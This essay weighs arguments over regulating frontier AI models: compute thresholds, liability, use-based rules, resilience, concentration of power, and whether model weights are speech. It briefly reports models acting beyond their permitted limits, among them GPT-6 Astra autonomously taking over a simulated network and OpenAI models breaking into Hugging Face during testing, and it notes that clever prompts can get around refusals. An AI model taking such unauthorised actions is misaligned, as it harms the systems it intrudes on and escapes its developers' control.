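Jeremy Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that AI models are general-purpose, so no developer can guarantee that its model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail threat. He says the only way to prevent misuse would be to withhold the full model and offer a narrow service instead. Willison (2024) quotes a later passage in which Howard warns that if makers were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools.

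Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, makes a similar point with two imaginary laws. One makes an artist liable for offence caused by anything others base on her work. The other makes a car manufacturer liable if someone uses one of its cars to carry a bomb into a market. Artists would release very little under the first law, and the manufacturer would try to keep control of every car under the second. Howell thinks SB 1047 and the EU AI Act put developers in this position, which is especially hard on those who publish their models for others to adapt.

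Demanding a guarantee would indeed amount to a ban, but California's SB 53 requires much less. Tarn has to publish how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow what it published, and it can do both no matter how its customers behave. American car makers can't prevent every crash either, yet they must certify that a new car meets federal safety standards before they sell it.

The comparison with pens also understates what a capable model contributes. A blackmailer with a pen still has to think up the threat, whereas GPT-6 Astra, once it had a goal, took over a simulated network by itself in the hardest test set by the UK's AI Security Institute. The less skill a criminal needs, the more the harm depends on the tool, and the stronger the case for expecting its maker to take care.

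Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them. Howard could reply that testing a model is a way of using it. In that case, use begins inside the laboratory, and a law that covered only customers would not have applied to the breach.

### Danger in the use

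Other critics would regulate how people use AI. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare experienced drivers taking big Ford trucks down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the trucks are more powerful. Likewise, a small model in a hospital may do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory.

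Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules about a model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants. These uses raise different problems and have little in common beyond technical facts such as the model's size and compute.

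Critics also warn that companies may escape a rule aimed at one technique by switching to another. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be as risky as genetically modified ones, or riskier.

Use-based rules can still apply before harm occurs. Howard would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and, for some connections, to complete safety checks first. He would also secure laboratories and equipment that could help someone make a pathogen. DNA printers might need new protections, but he thinks these would be far less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

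Rules on what a system could do often burden more people than a compute threshold does. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, republished an essay that makes this point about the EU AI Act and calls compute thresholds "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets". Another example is Colorado's 2024 AI law, which targeted discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and other matters. Cahill (2026) explains in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* that the law placed duties on businesses that use such systems as well as on their developers, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A small lender that had never trained a model could therefore have been covered.

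The number of people Colorado's law covered weakens the claim that regulating use is the lighter option, though it doesn't show that the law was bad, because discrimination in lending can harm many people. xAI also sued to block the law, claiming it violated the company's freedom of speech, so regulating use doesn't avoid the constitutional objections either.

The more serious problem is harm that nobody can repair. Punishing misuse works best when the culprit is easy to find and can pay for the damage. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, and payment can't undo deaths. If the company has published the model's weights, a court can't recall them.

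Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical for the danger in question. The danger must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the technical rule must outweigh its harms. Frazier and Reddie also accept that compute could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses. They mainly disagree with supporters of thresholds about what should happen after that.

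### How much precaution is enough

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Almost any new technology could be restricted if an imagined disaster were reason enough. The harm done by excessive caution is also easy to overlook, because people don't notice the absence of a medicine that was never invented.

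Synthetic biology gives this argument some support. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues recall the alarm in 2010 when a company announced a life form with a genome made by computer and chemistry. Commentators feared that amateurs would soon build viruses at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues see an "uncanny resemblance" between that panic and the debate about AI.

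The American government's response to synthetic biology was modest, however. Later in 2010 it published voluntary guidance asking companies that make DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The guidance left scientists free to work and added a check at a point where someone building a virus might have to buy materials. An early warning can justify that kind of precaution even if the predicted disaster never happens.

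Some people want much more precaution. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that in November four nonprofits asked a court to halt frontier development because of cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

The more a rule costs, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Suppose a model could cause $1 billion of damage. A $1 million audit is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of that damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. A ban that costs Tarn and its customers $500 million must lower the chance by more than 50 percentage points. But if someone counts human extinction as an almost infinite loss, the same arithmetic can justify nearly any rule, however unlikely the danger. Thierer objects to this kind of reasoning, and one way to limit it is to require evidence of how the harm would happen.

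The evidence is stronger for some dangers than for others. Models have already broken into real companies, so harm from hacking is no longer speculative. The best trial of novices in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, which makes a strict rule based on biological risk harder to defend. Thierer himself allows for precaution when a threat is immediate, catastrophic or irreversible.

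In 2023 Howard argued that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that AI had less than a 1% chance of transforming the world by 2043. The forecast could still be right, but a model could break into a hospital's computer systems without being capable of transforming the world.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather prepare society to withstand misuse than try to restrict access to powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They also point out that a model can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster when either asks it for a persuasive email. An email filter is better able to stop the fraud, and it works regardless of which model wrote the message.

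They call this approach resilience, and think limiting models to a few companies makes society brittle. If everyone relies on five companies to guard their weights, one theft could defeat the plan. Howard adds that open models would let security experts everywhere look for dangers and work on defences.

Recent experience partly supports these objections. Open-weight models have trailed the best models by only a few months, so any protection that depends on withholding hacking ability from criminals will probably be short-lived. Hospitals and water companies need better defences whether or not that ability is withheld.

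Slow adoption may protect society less than Narayanan and Kapoor hope. A hospital has to test new software, train its staff and find the money, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released. Defenders therefore benefit from a head start. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams first, withholding it from everyone else in order to improve resilience.

Resilience also takes different forms for different dangers. Guha and colleagues suggest that laboratories and suppliers of biological materials might be easier to control than models, which people can copy for free. A hacker may need only computers, so there is no equivalent supplier to watch.

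Narayanan and Kapoor support measures that produce better evidence, including incident reporting. Their argument is therefore much stronger against licensing and secrecy than against a duty to tell the public about dangers. If Tarn has to test Tarn-3 and report what it can do, defenders will know better what to prepare for.

### Who ends up with the power

Howard most fears that safety rules will concentrate power. If only licensed companies can build the best models, their employees will have the full versions while everyone else gets a restricted service. Those employees can use the models to build better ones, so the gap will grow. Ambitious people will then try to control the companies, steal the weights or take over the board that grants licences.

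He also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's list of what could go wrong if only a few companies can make leading models. For example, many products would share the same security flaws, and a handful of firms would decide what their models may say. Large companies might also capture the regulator, persuading it to serve their interests.

The usual reply is that the few companies that can afford to build a leading model can easily pay for an audit. This answers complaints about the expense but not Howard's point about permission, because officials could still prevent a rich newcomer from starting by refusing it a licence.

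Howard is also right that rules about release can leave the public with less access than the company's own staff. Reporting and audits counter that imbalance by letting outsiders learn something about what the company has. But a confidential report gives officials more power over Tarn without telling the public anything, so it makes sense to publish whatever would not help a thief or a competitor.

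He doubts that anyone could enforce a limit on compute, because volunteers could train a model together on home computers. A million home graphics cards, each doing 15 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 77 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Slow internet connections would make the real run much harder, because the cards must keep exchanging results. Still, a government determined to prevent every such run might have to monitor personal computers, which would be a terrible invasion of privacy. A reporting rule doesn't need that degree of control, and the government can still use it to learn about the large companies that build most leading models.

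### Are model weights speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program. American export rules treated such programs much like weapons and required him to get a licence first. He sued, arguing that source code (the instructions a programmer writes) was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, an official barrier to speaking rather than a penalty afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

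A district court agreed that source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein, objecting that the rules gave officials too much discretion and offered no prompt court review. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. From 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government.

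A developer who wanted to publish weights could make a similar argument, since researchers publish weights to share their work and other researchers study them. But the panel's reasoning relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads a trillion weights that way. In 2001 another appeals court held that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. American courts have not settled how this reasoning applies to weights. A court might well give them some protection and still allow a narrow rule against a dangerous function.

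In June 2026 the American government came close to testing the question. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Amazon researchers discovered the method and criticises the government for acting on evidence the public could not see.

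Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* describes a lawsuit by Legion, a customer that said it had instantly lost a tool central to its work. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks after imposing them, according to Mint's *The Anthropic Fable ban is over*. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that letting someone use a model counts as an export. It also cites an exception for software already widely available, which reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

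This sort of discretion troubled the judges in Bernstein's case. Officials used existing export rules, which also shows that they don't need a frontier AI law to restrict a model. A statute requiring written reasons and quick review would have protected Anthropic better than having no AI statute did.

Officials may also have motives besides safety. A federal judge ruled in August that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to punish the company for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The case concerned the company's own statements and didn't decide whether model weights are speech.

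Reporting duties raise the opposite problem because they force a company to speak. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI argues that this violates the First Amendment. In March a judge found that the law probably doesn't, reasoning that it gives customers useful information about a product (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026).

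xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could threaten the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The result depends largely on how strong a reason the court requires from the state. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, few disclosure laws would survive. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

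Plain facts are probably the safest thing for a government to make companies disclose. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a different California law, which made social media companies report their policies on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Reporting a compute figure doesn't require a company to express a comparable opinion. A requirement to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is harder to defend, because a company could argue that the state is making it take a position on a disputed subject.

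### Plutonium, peroxide, lockpicks and knives

The law already restricts some things purely because of what they make possible. Governments don't let private citizens keep plutonium at home, for example, even though nobody has ever set off a stolen nuclear bomb. Other dangerous objects are legal almost everywhere, and comparing the two groups suggests when restrictions are reasonable.

| Object | Harm from one serious misuse | Innocent uses | Ease of control | Typical rules |
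|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material, such as plutonium | A destroyed city | Few, mostly in specialised facilities | High, because it is rare and hard to make | Strict licensing and inspection |
| Explosive precursors, such as strong hydrogen peroxide | Dozens of deaths or more | Many in industry, fewer at home | Moderate, through sellers | The EU limits sales to the public, and sellers report suspicious purchases |
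| Lockpicks | A burglary | Locksmithing and a hobby | Low, because they are easy to make | Many places allow possession and punish criminal intent |
| Kitchen knives | A few deaths | Cooking in nearly every home | Very low | Britain restricts sales to children and carrying knives in public |
| Frontier model weights | Uncertain, from a break-in to possibly a pandemic | A very wide range | Fairly high before publication, almost none afterwards | Mainly reporting and testing |

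Governments strictly control plutonium but not kitchen knives, even though knives kill far more people. They do so because a single misuse of plutonium could be catastrophic, few people need it, and controls can work. Banning kitchen knives would burden almost everyone, and a murderer could easily find another weapon.

Frontier models fit neither pattern. They have nearly as many innocent users as knives do, but the worst harm they could cause might be closer to that of the items at the top of the table. They also become harder for a government to control as soon as somebody publishes the weights.

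Explosive precursors are the most useful comparison. In the EU, members of the public can buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations of up to 12%, while stronger solutions are reserved for professional users and, in some countries, licence holders. The 12% limit is a measurable threshold with no moral importance of its own. It keeps weak disinfectant on sale and makes the strong kind harder for a would-be bomber to buy. Sellers must also report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

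The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced hacking requests, is somewhat like the weak peroxide. But refusals are a less reliable limit than dilution, because a clever prompt may get around them. A model also isn't used up as peroxide is, and one copy can become a million.

The case for regulating what a model could do depends largely on how bad the worst misuse could be. If models are little more dangerous than lockpicks, punishing people who misuse them should be enough. Rules closer to those for plutonium become easier to justify if models can help a novice start a pandemic. Nobody yet knows how dangerous they are, so requiring tests of the most powerful models is a reasonable first step.

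### Does a compute threshold escape the objection?

Critics can say that a compute threshold still regulates what a system could do, only less directly. A government wants to know about Tarn's 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations only because they might produce a dangerous model. Defenders of thresholds reply that having to report the figure leaves Tarn free to build whatever it likes.

The critics are right about the reason for the rule, but the defenders are right about its effect, which matters more because the main objections concern lost freedom. A practical test is whether Tarn could comply with the duty regardless of Tarn-3's capabilities. It could always report its compute, but it might never be able to prove that the model was safe.

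| Instrument, from least to most restrictive | What Tarn may do |
|---|---|
| Reporting or publishing information | Build and release anything |
| Regular audits and capability evaluations | Build and release anything, after some expense and perhaps delay |
| Secure-development standard | Build anything it can protect and contain |
| Restricted access | Build anything, but offer some functions only to approved users |
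| Approval before release | Build anything, but release only what the regulator accepts |
| Permission before training | Build only what the regulator allows |

The details of an instrument can move it up or down this list. If Tarn must have an audit before every release and no auditor is available for a year, the requirement acts as a temporary ban on releases. A requirement to be able to shut down every copy of a model would in practice forbid Tarn from publishing the model's weights. Legislators should therefore check what a requirement would prevent, whatever it is called.

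The conditions set by Wang and colleagues are easiest to meet for the least restrictive measures. A government can't learn from rules about use that a dangerous model is being built, and a short report is a small burden for a frontier developer. Requiring permission before training is much harder to justify, because an official would have to predict what the model could do.

A mild rule can lead to a harsher one, as Howard fears, because a government that knows who is training large models can more easily stop the training. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting what officials may do with the reports and requiring a new law for any ban, but a later Congress could still pass that law.

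### Whether the instruments can work

Even a duty that restricts little is a waste of effort if companies can't comply with it or officials can't enforce it. Guha and colleagues, writing soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, examined four common proposals for regulating AI.

- **Disclosure.** Companies may be unable to collect what the law demands, and agencies need experts to check what they receive.
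- **Registration.** The criteria may not track risk, and an agency could face too many entries or widespread evasion.
- **Licensing.** It is hard to set one standard for a model with countless uses, and the system may protect established companies from competitors.
- **Auditing.** It can be effective but is expensive, and it depends on independent auditors and agreed criteria.

AB 2013 illustrates the trouble with disclosure. Popular AI considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. A published summary might name a dataset and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A compute figure is more useful because a regulator uses it to answer a narrower question.

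A compute threshold would at least keep a register of models short. But Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule may not achieve its aim. If a government restricted large language models to prevent biological attacks, people might turn to smaller private models, and officials would know less about what those people were doing.

They advised starting by finding out more about emerging risks, for example by requiring reports when something goes wrong. They also wanted the government to explore ways of overseeing outside auditors and to avoid creating a single new agency for AI. California has since adopted versions of the first two ideas through its incident reports and register of auditors.

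Incident reporting restricts developers very little and concerns events that have already happened, so even many opponents of licensing can accept it. Reporting rules still have to cover the right events, and California's definition of an incident may not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.
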